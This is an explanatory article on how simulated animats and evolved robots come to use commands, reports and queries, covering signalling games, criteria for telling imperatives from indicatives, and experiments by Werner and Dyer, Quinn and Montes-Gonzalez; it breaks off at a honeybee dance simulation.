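# How simulated agents with small neural networks come to command and question each other

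## What does it mean for one simulated agent to command another?

In the field of artificial life, researchers build simulated creatures to study behaviour, evolution and social life. A typical simulation has a population of agents that move about a small world, often a grid with food, obstacles or building material on it. Each agent, called an *animat*, has senses, a body and a controller that connects them. In many simulations, animats can also affect their neighbours at a distance through sounds, lights or bare symbols. Over many generations, or over one long life of trial and error, these signals can come to organise the whole group. For example, one animat emits a symbol and another responds by walking over, digging, laying a block or sending a symbol back.

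*Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language* (Wagner, Reggia and colleagues, 2003) gives two reasons for studying such worlds. The first is that communication leaves no meaningful fossil record, so theories of its origin are hard to test, and a theorist who builds a simulation must at least state every assumption. The second is the hope that the same principles will work for software agents and teams of robots.

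Observers tend to call some of the signals between animats commands and others reports or questions. These terms come from human language, where grammar usually distinguishes them. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) contrasts "The door is closed" with "Close the door". Both sentences concern a closed door, but the first informs and the second directs, and English marks the difference by dropping the subject from the second. Animats have no grammar. One controller sends a symbol to another, and the receiver does something. An observer who sees only this cannot tell whether the symbol directed the receiver to act or informed it of a fact on which it then acted.

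### The animat's controller

A *neural controller* is a small neural network that turns what an animat senses into what it does and signals. Its inputs are numbers, such as 1 if food is ahead and 0 if not. Each connection from an input to an output has a weight. To compute an output, the network multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products and a constant, and compares the sum with a threshold or passes it through a smooth curve. Each output stands for an act or a signal, and the animat carries out whichever has a strong enough output.

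Suppose an animat has two inputs, *h*, which is 1 when it hears a certain call, and *e*, which is 1 when its energy is low. Its single output, "walk towards the call", switches on when the weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant is above zero. If the weights are 2 and 0 and the constant is −1, the total is 2*h* − 1, and the animat walks towards every call, whatever its energy level. If the weights are 1 and 1 and the constant is −1.5, the total is *h* + *e* − 1.5, and it walks only when it hears the call and its energy is low. The call and the wiring are the same in both cases, so the difference in how the animat responds comes from the weights and the constant.

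Working controllers have more inputs and outputs than this, and often a layer of hidden units in between. Some are recurrent, meaning part of the network's activity at one moment feeds back in as input at the next, which gives the animat a short memory. Other simulations use lookup tables or hand-written rules instead of neural networks.

Programmers rarely choose the weights by hand. One way to find good ones is *neuroevolution*, in which the program scores each animat on how well it does, copies the networks of the more successful ones with small random changes, discards the rest, and repeats the cycle for many generations. Wagner and colleagues describe a very simple example, a 1995 experiment by Levin. Each agent's genome specified two matrices of numbers, one for turning its internal state into a visible pattern and one for guessing other agents' states from their patterns. (Such a matrix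 does the same arithmetic as a single layer of weights.) An agent scored points when its partner guessed its state well. In each generation, the program replaced the worst two-thirds of the population with altered offspring of the best third. With four states and four signals, most populations settled on one shared code.

The other way is *reinforcement learning*, which changes a controller during an agent's life so that rewarded choices become more likely. It can give credit to a single choice, whereas evolution selects whole networks by how well their agents do over a lifetime. The two methods also differ in whose benefit drives the change. Wagner and colleagues conclude from the early simulations that evolving populations agree on a code most readily when at least the signaller gains from being understood. In a learning population, an agent will adopt a signal only if doing so earns it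 rewards.

### Signals, cues and what the designer leaves open

An animat can make use of another without any signal passing between them. If animats gather wherever food is plentiful, a hungry one can find food by walking towards a crowd. The crowd is then a *cue*, because it guides the newcomer but did not form in order to guide anyone. A *signal* is an act or output that affects a receiver and that evolved, was learned or was designed because of that effect. If some animats evolve to flash a light beside food because the flash brings useful company, the flash is a signal. *Self-Assembling Games* (Barrett and Skyrms, 2015) treats cue-reading, sensory manipulation and signalling as separate games, each of which may grow out of simpler ritualised behaviour. In cue-reading the receiver adapts, in sensory manipulation the sender adapts, and in signalling both do.

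The word "because" depends on a particular notion of function. Artiga (2014), in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the usual biological version, on which the function of a trait is the effect that explains why selection favoured earlier traits of its type. For example, the filtering of blood explains why there are kidneys. The reward that followed earlier uses explains a learned signal, and the programmer's purpose explains a designed one. A trait or signal can fail to perform its function. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which fires uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye.

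A signal should count as a *command* if its function is to make the receiver perform a particular act, and as a *report* if its function is to inform the receiver about the state of the world, leaving the receiver to choose how to act. A command that nobody obeys is still a command if obedience explains why the signal exists.

The amount of evidence needed to apply these labels depends on what the designer has already decided. Every simulation of communication has a channel, a meaning for each signal and a pattern of use, and the designer can fix each of these or leave it open.

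The channel is the means by which one agent reaches another. Most programmers fix it by wiring an output of one network to an input of the next. In another 1995 experiment that Wagner and colleagues review, Hutchins and Hazlehurst set aside one layer of each agent's network as a "verbal layer", whose activity could pass to other agents. Channels between simulated robots may be less fixed. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) cites robots that signal with coloured lights, where the sender controls the colour but an obstacle can hide the light. A designer could even provide only wheels and sensors, so that a signal could arise only if some ordinary movement came to serve as one. Saying that communication emerged in such a system means that signals came to exist at all.

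A signal's meaning is its effect on the receiver. Meaning is *built-in* when the programmer fixes that effect and the agents learn only when to use the signal. It is *emergent* when the signal starts with no set effect and gains one through evolution or learning. Hutchins and Hazlehurst's agents saw twelve pictures of the phases of the moon and developed distinct, shared patterns of activity for them without being told which pattern should go with which phase. Werner and Dyer's mate-finding animats also began with sounds that meant nothing.

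*Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation*, a dissertation that Michael Williams wrote at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2006 and made public in 2025, is about signal use, meaning when to send a signal and to whom. Williams observes that an organism needs to know when and how to use its capacity to transmit information, as well as having that capacity. In his simulation, NEC-DAC, rival tribes build towers with the help of signals whose meanings are built in, and habits of using those signals emerge.

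"The animats evolved commands" can therefore refer to three quite different findings. If a signal's meaning is built in, we can tell whether it is a command by reading its effect in the program. If the meaning emerges, we have to examine the trained agents, and we need a criterion for deciding what counts as a command. Philosophers and game theorists have looked for one in a very small model.

### The Lewis signalling game

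The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in his book *Convention* in 1969 to show how signals could acquire meaning without prior agreement. *Communication and Representation* (2020) calls the signalling game a "minimal model" of communication in general. In its simplest form there are two states of the world, two signals and two acts. Chance picks a state, each with probability one half. The sender sees the state and sends a signal. The receiver sees the signal, but not the state, and performs an act. Act 1 is right in state 1 and act 2 is right in state 2. Both players get 1 if the act is right and 0 otherwise.

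The sender has four possible rules, and so has the receiver. The average payoffs, which Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, sets out in full, are these:

| Sender's rule | Receiver: act 1 on signal 1, act 2 on signal 2 | Receiver: act 2 on signal 1, act 1 on signal 2 | Receiver: always act 1 | Receiver: always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 in state 1, signal 2 in state 2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
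| Signal 2 in state 1, signal 1 in state 2 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always signal 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always signal 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two cells contain a 1, one for each perfect code. In the upper left cell, the sender uses signal 1 for state 1 and signal 2 for state 2, and the receiver responds to signal 1 with act 1 and to signal 2 with act 2. The receiver is right every time, so the average payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. The other perfect code swaps the two signals and has the same average, so the signals' meanings are conventional. A receiver that ignores signals and always performs act 1 is right only in state 1, and averages ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. A sender and receiver that use opposite codes are wrong every time and would do better not to communicate.

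Either perfect code is stable once it exists, because a player that changes its rule while the other keeps its own does worse. Agents can also learn such a code without starting from one. Chen describes a standard form of reinforcement learning in which the sender has an urn for each state and the receiver has an urn for each signal. Every urn starts with one ball for each option, which *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) calls a common choice. Each player draws a ball at random and takes the option it represents. After a success, each player returns the ball and adds another of the same kind. After a failure, the urns' contents stay the same.

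Suppose that on the first round the state is 1, the sender draws signal 1 and the receiver draws act 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now holds two balls for signal 1 and one for signal 2, and the receiver's urn for signal 1 holds two balls for act 1 and one for act 2. The next time state 1 occurs, the chance of success is ⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ½, or about 0.61. In state 2 the chance has dropped to ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ½, or about 0.42, because the sender may still send signal 1 and the receiver is now more likely to respond with act 1. This chance success has raised the average over both states from 0.5 to about 0.51 and begun to establish a convention.

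Evolution can also produce signalling codes. Huttegger reports that when both states are equally likely, a standard model of natural selection almost surely carries a population to one of the two perfect codes. This outcome is no longer guaranteed when one state is more common. If state 1 occurs nine times in ten, a receiver that always performs act 1 already earns 0.9, so a code can add at most 0.1. Skyrms's *Signals* (2010) presents unequal probabilities as the "bad news" for the emergence of signalling. With more states and signals, populations can also settle on codes that only partly work.

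Signal 1 could still be either a report or a command. Before a signal arrives, an onlooker would give each state and each act a probability of one half. Once the players use a perfect code, signal 1 makes both state 1 and act 1 certain. Narrowing two equally likely possibilities to one provides one bit of information, so the signal carries one bit about the state and one bit about the act. "State 1 obtains" and "perform act 1" therefore fit the players' behaviour equally well.

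Lewis distinguished signals-that, which indicate, from signals-to, which direct, and called a signal neutral if either description fits. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (Franke, 2012) describes the meanings that evolve in signalling games as apparent hybrids of assertion and directive. Modellers have mostly favoured the descriptive reading. As a rough measure of this shift, Zubek and colleagues counted words in two books published four decades apart. "Information" appears 11 times in Lewis's book and 358 times in Skyrms's *Signals*, while "coordination" falls from 138 to 7. They complain that the emphasis on description has led modellers to neglect how signals direct action.

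### Telling a command from a report

Ruth Millikan holds that simple signals are both directive and descriptive, so we don't have to choose between the two. She begins with a grocery list that doesn't match what is in the bag. The bag is wrong if the list is a shopping list, but the list is wrong if it is an inventory of what someone has bought. In her account, a representation is directive when its function is to guide whatever uses it into producing the situation it represents. It is descriptive when that situation must already hold for the user's response to succeed in the normal way.

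A hen's food call meets both conditions. Its function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it directs them to come and eat. It can do them good only if there is food where the hen is calling, so it also describes the place as having food. Millikan calls such signals "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She argues that they are more primitive than a report joined to a command. She assumes that a chick approaches in direct response to the call, without first forming a belief that food is there and reasoning from its wish to eat. Pure reports and pure commands both need a receiver that can combine facts with goals.

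Artiga objects that the pushmi-pullyu idea applies to too many representations. In the theory of representation that Millikan and others hold, every representation has a producer and a user, and the user always has the function of bringing about some effect. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, for example, the function of the listening beavers' response is to get them away from danger. Under the same theory, a representation that has the function of making its user bring about an effect also directs the user to bring it about. It follows that every representation has directive content, including those the theory was meant to treat as purely descriptive. Artiga leaves open whether to give up the pushmi-pullyu idea or revise the theory, but a label that applies to every representation cannot help us sort an animat's signals.

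Following a suggestion by Lewis, Simon Huttegger classified signals by which party has to deliberate. A signal is imperative if the sender must work out what to do and the receiver must simply act, and indicative if the sender passes on what it sees and the receiver must work out what to do. Deliberation can be any process that turns information into an output, so the criterion does not require conscious thought.

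The criterion helps make sense of the California ground squirrel's alarm calls. The squirrels have one call that seems to be for hawks and another that seems to be for ground predators, but field researchers found that they sometimes give the "hawk" call for a ground predator that is already close and the "ground" call for a hawk that is still far away. The calls look unreliable as names for kinds of predator, but they are consistent if, as Huttegger suggests, the "hawk" call is an order to escape at once and the "ground" call is news of a danger that leaves time to choose. Huttegger applies the same reasoning to the calls of vervet monkeys, which Millikan had put in the pushmi-pullyu class. Huttegger treats the leopard call as imperative because it usually sends the listeners straight up a tree, while the snake call makes them stand up and look around, which leaves the decision to them.

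Huttegger then turned the idea into a game in which each player also chooses whether to deliberate, in addition to the sender choosing a signal and the receiver choosing an act. In state 1, the pair earns 1 only if the sender deliberates, the receiver does not, and the receiver performs act 1. In state 2, the pair earns 1 only if the receiver deliberates, the sender does not, and the receiver performs act 2. Each player has sixteen possible rules instead of four, and exactly two combinations of rules earn 1 in both states. In each of these combinations, one signal is imperative and the other is indicative.

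Critics have raised two objections to this criterion. According to Chen, Kevin Zollman pointed out that both signals in Huttegger's game still carry perfect information about the state and the act, although one expects a report to be informative about the world and a command about what to do. Franke objected that linguists do not identify imperatives by finding out who deliberated. Chen considers this objection weaker for animal signals, which Huttegger also meant to cover. The criterion is also hard to apply to animats. A simple network with no feedback performs the same multiplications whatever signal comes in, so nothing in its workings shows that it deliberated over one signal and merely reacted to another.

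In 2011, Zollman proposed that a signal is imperative if it carries perfect information about the act and less than perfect information about the state, and indicative if the reverse is true. The game needs a second receiver to separate the two. For example, two animats might have to divide two jobs, fetching and building. In state 1 the first animat should fetch and the second should build, and in state 2 they should swap. The sender sees the state and can send each of them a signal.

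In one solution, the sender broadcasts the same signal to both animats, signal 1 in state 1 and signal 2 in state 2, and each animat has learned which job to do in each state. Anyone who overhears signal 1 knows the state, but not whether the animat that received it will fetch or build. The signal is a report because it carries one bit about the state and none about the act. In the other solution, the sender addresses each animat separately, giving signal 1 to whichever one should fetch and signal 2 to whichever one should build. Signal 1 is then a command, because it reveals what the animat that received it will do but gives no information about the state, since one of the animats receives it in either state.

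Two animats with identical controllers can follow the addressed signals, since both respond to signal 1 in the same way. They cannot use the broadcast unless some other input distinguishes them, because it requires them to respond differently to the same signal. Neuroevolution tends to produce populations of near-copies, which should therefore be able to use orders of this kind more easily than reports.

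Chen's main objection is that commands and reports never occur together in Zollman's game. The pair settles on a code made up entirely of reports or entirely of commands, whereas a language has both. The averaging is another weakness, because if we follow only the first animat, signal 1 goes with state 1 and with fetching under both codes, so the asymmetry disappears, leaving the ordinary Lewis game. And if a receiver in the ordinary game performs the wrong act by mistake one time in ten, each signal still carries one bit about the state but only about 0.53 of a bit about the act. Strictly applied, the criterion then counts each signal as a report, although the receiver has gained no freedom of choice.

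Chen's alternative puts both kinds of signal into one code. The sender sees two features of the world, A and B, and the receiver sees a third, C. Each has two values. The right act depends only on B when A has its first value, and on both B and C when A has its second. The sender's message has two parts, each with two possible forms. In the codes that interest Chen, one part tracks A and the other tracks B. The part that tracks A works like a grammatical marker: one form means that the message is enough to act on, and the other means that the receiver should also take its own observation into account.

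With four situations to report and four possible messages, there are 24 perfect codes. In eight of them, each part of the message tracks one feature. In the other sixteen, the parts make sense only in combination. When simulated agents learned a perfect code by reinforcement, it was one of the eight about a third of the time, the share expected by chance. So the learning process can produce marked commands but doesn't favour them. Chen also concedes that a determined critic could treat the marker as one more report, about feature A.

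For animats, the most valuable idea in this work is that a command is enough by itself to determine the receiver's act, while a report also depends on something in the receiver. This fits Huttegger's remark that indicatives guide behaviour only in combination with other indicatives. An experimenter can test for the difference in any controller by keeping the signal constant, changing everything else that the receiver senses, and seeing whether the act changes. The animat with the sum 2*h* − 1 approaches every call whatever its energy, so the call works as a command to approach. The animat with the sum *h* + *e* − 1.5 approaches only when hungry, so for it the same call works as a report that there is something worth having.

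The test needs refining, because a signal that produced the same muscle movement in all circumstances would pass it perfectly. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, would call that signal a trigger. When a motor neuron fires, the muscle contracts, but describing the neuron as telling the muscle to contract adds nothing. Ward holds that a state directs only if it helps to bring about an outcome by a route that can vary with conditions. Ward discusses states inside a single nervous system, but the point also applies to signals between bodies. An animat that obeys "come here" should walk south if it is north of the caller and west if it is east of the caller, and it should head for the caller however hungry it is. A signal that merely raises one motor output is still a command if its function is to produce that act, but only a minimal one.

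### Queries need a second turn

A *query* is a signal whose function is to obtain a report from the receiver. A symbol of any form is a query if it reliably draws out information and exists because it does so. A command or report can lead to a reward in one step, when the receiver acts on it. A query can lead to a reward only after the receiver replies and the asker uses the reply.

A small extension of the Lewis game shows how much asking a question can help. Suppose a builder must choose between two acts, and the right one depends on one of two facts, each equally likely to be true or false. The builder knows which fact matters this time, and each matters equally often. A scout can see both facts but can send only one of two symbols. If the builder cannot ask, the scout can do no better than report the same fact every time. The builder is then always right when that fact matters and right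 half the time when the other does, for an average of 0.75. If the builder can first send one of two symbols to show which fact it needs, the pair can be right every time. Asking therefore adds 0.25 to the average, minus whatever time or energy the extra turn uses.

That gain is much harder to find than the gain from a simple signal. In the Lewis game, two of the 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of rules are perfect, or one in eight. Here the builder needs one rule for what to ask and another for how to act on its need and the reply, which makes 4 × 16 = 64 possibilities. The scout's reply can depend on the question and on both facts, which makes 256. Of the resulting 16,384 combinations, eight are perfect, or one in 2,048. Neither varying the question nor making the reply depend on it brings any benefit until the other agent does its part.

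Questioning also requires more complex controllers. The asker must respond to missing information, whereas an ordinary signaller only has to respond to something that is present. If the asker can no longer sense its need when the reply arrives, it must have stored what it asked, which requires a recurrent network or some other memory. The answerer must respond to the incoming signal by sending another, even though this puts it at some disadvantage and it often has no immediate use for the information.

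Modellers have begun to build exchanges of this kind. *Language Games and the Emergence of Discourse* (Barrett and VanDrunen, 2021) presents one game in which agents might learn to start a meaningful exchange and another in which subtler forms of discourse might arise along with the language. *Neuro-Symbolic Causal Reasoning Meets Signaling Game for Emergent Semantic Communications* (2022) describes a game in which the listener asks the speaker a series of questions and pieces together a description of an event from the answers. Earlier replies affect how the exchange continues. Both agents know the available symbols from the start, so only the symbols' meanings and use emerge. Chen lists the emergence of reports, commands and queries together in one population among the underdeveloped areas of the subject.

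## How do commands evolve when signals start without meaning?

In Werner and Dyer's mate-finding simulation of 1991, sounds came to steer the animats that heard them. The females could see but not move, and the males could move but not see. *Toward Synthesizing Artificial Neural Networks that Exhibit Cooperative Intelligent Behavior* (Dyer, 1994) describes a grid whose opposite edges joined, so a male that walked off one side came back on the other. Each female sensed the position and heading of any male in the five-by-five square of cells around her. Her network produced a sound, which the program copied into the network of every male in the square. Each male's network turned the sound into one of four actions: turning left, turning right, moving forward or standing still.

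The networks began with random weights, according to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, and Wagner and colleagues list them as recurrent. The program did not score communication. When a male landed on a female's cell, they mated, and the program created a male and a female from their genes through recombination and mutation. It placed the offspring at random and removed one male and one female at random, which kept the population the same size. An agent could therefore pass on its genes only by reaching a mate or by guiding one to it. Dyer thought it important not to select for communication directly. MacLennan's simulation of the same year did select for it, giving two agents a credit whenever one's action matched a symbol the other had posted about its surroundings.

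### From "I am here" to "turn left"

A male that ignores all sounds and walks in a straight line finds a mate on about one in five crossings of a female's square, because only the middle of the square's five lanes leads to her. Perfect directions would make every crossing succeed, so selection has a lot of room to raise this rate.

The improvement came in stages. Wagner and colleagues report that the females at first only signalled their presence. These signals gave no direction, but males could use them to behave differently when a female was near, for instance by searching the neighbourhood instead of walking on. Later the females evolved to signal directions, in effect "turn left" or "straight ahead", and the males evolved to follow them.

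For example, three sounds are enough to guide the male to the female from anywhere in the square if "left" and "right" mean turning on the spot. Relative to the male, the female can be in any of 24 cells. The female makes the "forward" sound when it is in one of the ten cells in the two rows ahead of the male. It makes the "right" sound in the six cells that are to the male's right and either level with or behind the male, and the "left" sound in the remaining eight. After each step, the female looks again and makes the sound that fits the male's new position.

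The later signals are commands on every criterion that applies to them. Under this code, "forward" determines the male's next act but not which of ten cells the female is in. If all 24 cells are equally likely, each sound carries about 1.6 of the 4.6 bits needed to give the female's position, but all the information about the male's next act. Zollman proposed this pattern for an imperative. The signals also fit Huttegger's criterion, because the female's network converts a position and a heading into a move, and the male's network only has to carry it out. They have the function of commands too, since females whose sounds produced the correct turn left more offspring, so obedience explains why the sounds exist.

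The designers made this outcome likely, however. Varying everything but the signal reveals almost nothing here, because a male sensed only sounds, and only the memory in its recurrent network could make it respond differently to the same sound. If each male had also had a compass, a report such as "the female is to the north of you" would have worked as well as a command, because the male could have combined it with its own heading. These males were blind and had no compass, so they could not use such a report. Whether a population evolves commands or reports depends partly on who has the information needed to choose the act, and in this world only the females had it.

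The program did not determine which sound stood for which turn, and separate groups settled on different conventions, as arbitrary as the two perfect codes of the Lewis game. These dialects competed, and they hindered mating between groups, since a male from one group would misinterpret the directions of a female from another. When Werner and Dyer put a partly permeable barrier across the grid, a second group with its own dialect survived behind it indefinitely, despite occasional migrants.

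### The bootstrap problem

Selection can favour females that give directions only if some males already respond to them, and responsive males only if some females already make sounds worth responding to. In *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* (2001), Quinn introduces this difficulty, often called the *bootstrap problem*, with the biologist John Maynard Smith's remark that "a signal will not be understood the first time it is made". Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication in evolved e-puck robots*, cites a proof by Scott-Phillips and colleagues that a population in which nobody sends and nobody responds is evolutionarily stable. Communication may then fail to appear even where both sides would gain from it. It is even harder to start if calling uses energy, because the first animat to call loses energy and gets nothing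 back.

Signals in Werner and Dyer's population gained meaning by accident, and the design made this easy. A female's random network always produced some output when a male was near, and a male's random network always responded to it in some way. The first generation therefore already contained thousands of meaningless combinations of signal and response, and selection only had to favour those that happened to work.

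Collins, whose ant colonies Dyer also describes, had to intervene before his colonies evolved to lay scent trails from food to the nest and follow them. In the version that finally worked, he forced every ant to release scent from generation 1,000 to generation 2,000, whatever its network's output. At generation 2,001 he returned control to the networks, and the amount of scent fell sharply. By generation 2,100 the ants were both laying trails and following them. Collins attributed this to the forced trails, which had made following useful enough to evolve. Once followers existed, an ant that leaked a little scent on the way home led others to the food, and its colony did better.

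Other modellers have removed the problem by linking signalling and responding. Wagner and colleagues describe a 2001 simulation by Reggia and colleagues in which a single gene made an agent both give food calls and walk towards them, so two neighbouring mutants could benefit immediately. Food calls evolved most often when food sites were rich but few and offspring stayed near their parents. Wagner and colleagues consider it an important limitation that no agent could listen without also calling.

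Random error can also get signalling started. In simulations by Grim and colleagues, agents had to use energy to open their mouths and feed, and they gave a food call only after finding food. The ideal agent keeps its mouth shut until it hears a call, so a population of ideal agents never eats or calls. Once the program made agents choose the wrong act now and then, an agent would sometimes open its mouth by mistake, find food and call.

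Quinn objected that most earlier simulations, including Werner and Dyer's, gave agents a dedicated communication channel. In their simulation, the females' sounds served only as signals, and the males could hear nothing else. Such a model can show a population agreeing on a code, but it cannot explain why an animal would have made the sounds, or listened for them, before there was any communication.

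Biologists have two explanations that avoid the paradox, and in both, either the signal or the response already exists for another reason. Animals may evolve to react to a cue, such as the movements that come before an attack, and the animals producing the cue may then evolve to exploit the reaction. Alternatively, a signal may trigger a response that evolved for something else. For example, the male of one water mite species courts by trembling its legs, which sends vibrations through the water, and the female's response seems to have evolved for catching prey. Neither process can occur in a simulation where signals and responses have no other use.

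### Robots that agree on a leader

Quinn built a simulation in which commands could evolve from signals that started without meaning. The agents were Khepera robots, small cylinders with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect objects up to about 5 cm away. They had no lights, sounds or symbols to signal with. Quinn placed two robots within range of each other and gave them ten seconds to move 25 cm together without colliding or moving out of range. The sensors can detect a nearby object but not which way it is facing, so the robots could not simply line up their headings and drive off. One had to lead and the other had to follow, and nothing in their starting state determined which robot would lead.

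Each robot's network evolved in a population of 180. The program tested each network 90 times, from 45 starting arrangements and with a different partner each time, and gave both partners the same score. Of 30 runs of 2,000 generations each, 27 produced robots that succeeded almost every time. In all 27, the final robots were nearly identical, and each could take either role.

Quinn analysed one run in detail. Both robots begin by turning anticlockwise on the spot. The first to face its partner drives up close and rocks back and forth, between about a quarter of a centimetre and two centimetres away. When the second robot, which is still turning, comes to face the first, it backs off, and the first follows it for the rest of the trial.

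In each robot's network, one neuron fires constantly when there is no input and keeps the robot turning. As the robot turns towards its partner, a sensor at its front left detects the partner first. If the partner is so close that this sensor stays at or near its maximum for three time steps in a row, another neuron fires and the robot reverses. If the partner is further away, the robot keeps turning until a sensor nearer the front responds and drives it forward, towards its partner. The same network therefore produces the signal in one robot and the response in the other, depending on which finished turning first.

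The close approach can reasonably be called a command, because it exists to make the other robot reverse and is enough on its own to do so. It is an odd command, though, since the robot that gives it ends up following the robot that obeys. Ward's objection about triggers also has some force here, because the signal works by saturating one sensor, and any object held equally close would presumably have the same effect. We would expect this if the response came first and the signal evolved to set it off.

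The record of the run confirms that order. By generation 20 the robots drove straight ahead, which earned some score but soon separated them from their partners. Between generations 50 and 100 they evolved to avoid collisions by stopping or turning when something was near. When two robots met head-on, these habits produced a deadlock in which each edged forward and backed away in turn. By generation 110 a new type of robot had appeared that reversed after being close to another robot for a long time, which cleared the way for its partner to drive forward after it. Until about generation 370 the population contained both types, and only a mixed pair could break a deadlock. In the same period the robots began to circle when they sensed nothing, which made such meetings more common. The complete routine, in which one kind of robot could play both parts, took roughly another 1,000 generations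 to evolve.

So reversing was useful before any robot signalled, because the other robot was going to drive forward anyway. Coming close was originally the result of poor steering, and it became a signal only when robots evolved to do it in order to set off the reversal. Quinn offered the simulation as a proof of concept. Its detailed history of one run shows that commands can evolve from parts that evolved for other purposes, but not how often signals begin this way.

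*The rise and evolution of a referential code in populations of bee-like agents* (Chrupała, 2026) summarises a later experiment by Bernard and colleagues (2023). A sender perceived which of several sites held food, and a receiver had to reach that site. The two met in a shared zone, where the sender could vary the strength of a signal. Over tens of thousands of generations, the pairs made little use of signal strength. Receivers instead came to rely on when the sender arrived in the zone and how long it stayed. These cues began as by-products of the sender's movements, and senders then evolved to exaggerate them. Signal strength would have been more efficient, but it became the main way of communicating only when the experimenters suppressed the cues.

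Movement and signalling can be hard to separate even when robots have a channel for signals. In a 2007 study, Marocco and Nolfi simulated robots that had to navigate as a group. They found that the robots' signals and other behaviour had adapted to each other so closely that, in Montes-Gonzalez's summary, neither made sense without the other. Wagner and colleagues describe a similar study by Di Paolo, in which two agents looking for each other synchronised the rhythm of their calls with that of their movements. An observer who records only the signals in such systems, and tries to work out what each one commands, will miss part of what makes the receiver act.

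### When is a signal worth evolving?

Even after agents overcome the bootstrap problem, a signal doesn't help them if it carries only information that the receiver could find alone. MacLennan argued in 1991 that communication emerges only when some agents can perceive things that would help others who cannot perceive them. Montes-Gonzalez tested the idea by giving robots the missing information directly.

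The agents were two simulated e-pucks, wheeled robots about 7 cm across, in a walled arena one metre square. A circular patch of food with a radius of 10 cm covered about 3 per cent of the floor, and a robot could detect it only by driving over it. Each trial lasted 60 seconds. At each moment a robot could send a signal or stay silent. The signal had no content, but the other robot could sense its direction and strength. Each robot's controller was a recurrent network with 17 inputs, 16 memory units and 1,768 adjustable numbers. Both robots in a team had the same network and differed only in the starting values of two inputs called fear and hunger.

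The program evolved 48 such networks for 150 generations. A team's score was the average fraction of the trial that its two robots spent on the food. The score did not reward signalling or approaching the other robot. After each run, Montes-Gonzalez tested the best network in 100 new trials, both as it had evolved and with the signal switched off. He ran this experiment three times. He also ran it once with a compass that gave each robot the direction and nearness of the food, and three times in a larger arena, 1.5 metres square, with 90-second trials.

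| Run | Signals while on food | Signals while off food | Score | Score with signal switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small arena, first run | 96.3% | 1.3% | 0.588 | 0.460 |
| Small arena, second run | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Small arena, third run | 82.5% | 99.8% | 0.600 | 0.103 |
| Small arena with compass | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| Large arena, first run | 78.3% | 97.9% | 0.229 | 0.082 |
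| Large arena, second run | 98.9% | 2.5% | 0.551 | 0.378 |
| Large arena, third run | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.387 | 0.389 |

With the compass, the robots drove almost straight to the food and signalling died out, falling below 1.5 per cent by generation 65 and reaching zero by generation 90. This is a single run, but the result is hard to explain without the compass, since nothing else in the experiment changed. It may also help explain a finding from Werner and Dyer's later work. They built a richer world, with predators, prey and the means to make several kinds of sound, but Wagner and colleagues report that signalling did not evolve in it because the animats found another solution. As Dyer describes that world, every creature gave off a smell that revealed its species and sex, and made more noise the faster it moved, so others could already sense much of what a call might have conveyed.

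Without the compass, three runs in the small arena reached nearly the same score by different means. In the first, the robots signalled almost only while on the food, where they were about 74 times as likely to be signalling as elsewhere, so a signal was excellent evidence that food lay in the direction it came from. In the second, the robots never signalled and searched alone. In the third, they signalled nearly all the time, pausing occasionally when on the food, so each served as a beacon for the other.

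Hearing the beacon is almost no evidence of food, because the robots signal slightly less when they are on the food than when they are off it. Silence is better evidence, since a robot on the food is silent about a sixth of the time and a robot elsewhere almost never is. But a robot cannot sense where a silent partner is, so it has to rely on memory or wait for the signal to resume. A robot following a beacon will also sometimes drive towards a partner that has found nothing, though this wastes little time in a small arena, where two searching robots soon cross the food anyway.

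The difference showed in the large arena, where food covered about 1.4 per cent of the floor. Robots with a food call scored 0.551, robots that searched alone without signalling 0.387, and robots with a beacon only 0.229. Montes-Gonzalez also moved the networks that had evolved in the small arena to the large one. The food call again did best, losing only 5 per cent of its score. The beacon lost 23 per cent and the silent search 36 per cent, so this time the beacon came out ahead of the silent search. He had expected the harder task to make signalling more common, but two runs out of three evolved it in each arena. These are too few runs to show how often each strategy appears. The silent runs do suggest that the bootstrap problem remains an obstacle, since their robots never evolved a food call, though they would have gained from one.

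The food call is very close to that of Millikan's hen, and this experiment gives no reason to prefer calling it a statement or a command. Montes-Gonzalez glosses it as "I am on the food" and calls it referential, meaning that it stands for a state of the world. The receiver responded by heading for the sender, which fits "come here" equally well. Robots that heard the call while already on the food stayed there, but the patch is so small that staying is much the same as approaching the partner, so their behaviour doesn't separate the two readings.

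Montes-Gonzalez also tested robots with fixed routines for exploring and avoiding obstacles. A model of the basal ganglia, brain structures thought to select between competing actions, chose at each moment between these routines and the evolving network. Scores fell to between 0.26 and 0.37. The avoidance routine treated the partner as an obstacle just when the two needed to be together, and the fixed routines kept interrupting the network's own search. When the model's selection priorities could evolve along with the network, the avoidance routine weakened in all three runs, but a helpful signal evolved in only one.

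That looks like the reverse of Quinn's result, in which a signal evolved from collision avoidance. The results probably differ because an existing response helps a signal evolve only if selection can change that response. Quinn's robots could evolve from backing away from whatever was near to backing away and leading. The e-pucks' avoidance routine was fixed, so it could lose influence but never change into something else.

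### Changing a code without losing it

Honeybees returning from a good patch of flowers perform a waggle dance, whose direction tells other bees where to fly. Species that dance on a horizontal comb point straight at the food. Species with vertical combs cannot do this, so they use gravity as a reference. Straight up stands for the direction of the sun, and a dance 30 degrees to the right of vertical means the food is 30 degrees to the right of the sun. Biologists have usually assumed that pointing came first, though a reconstruction published in 2026 disputes this. Chrupała simulated both the rise of pointing and the switch to gravity.

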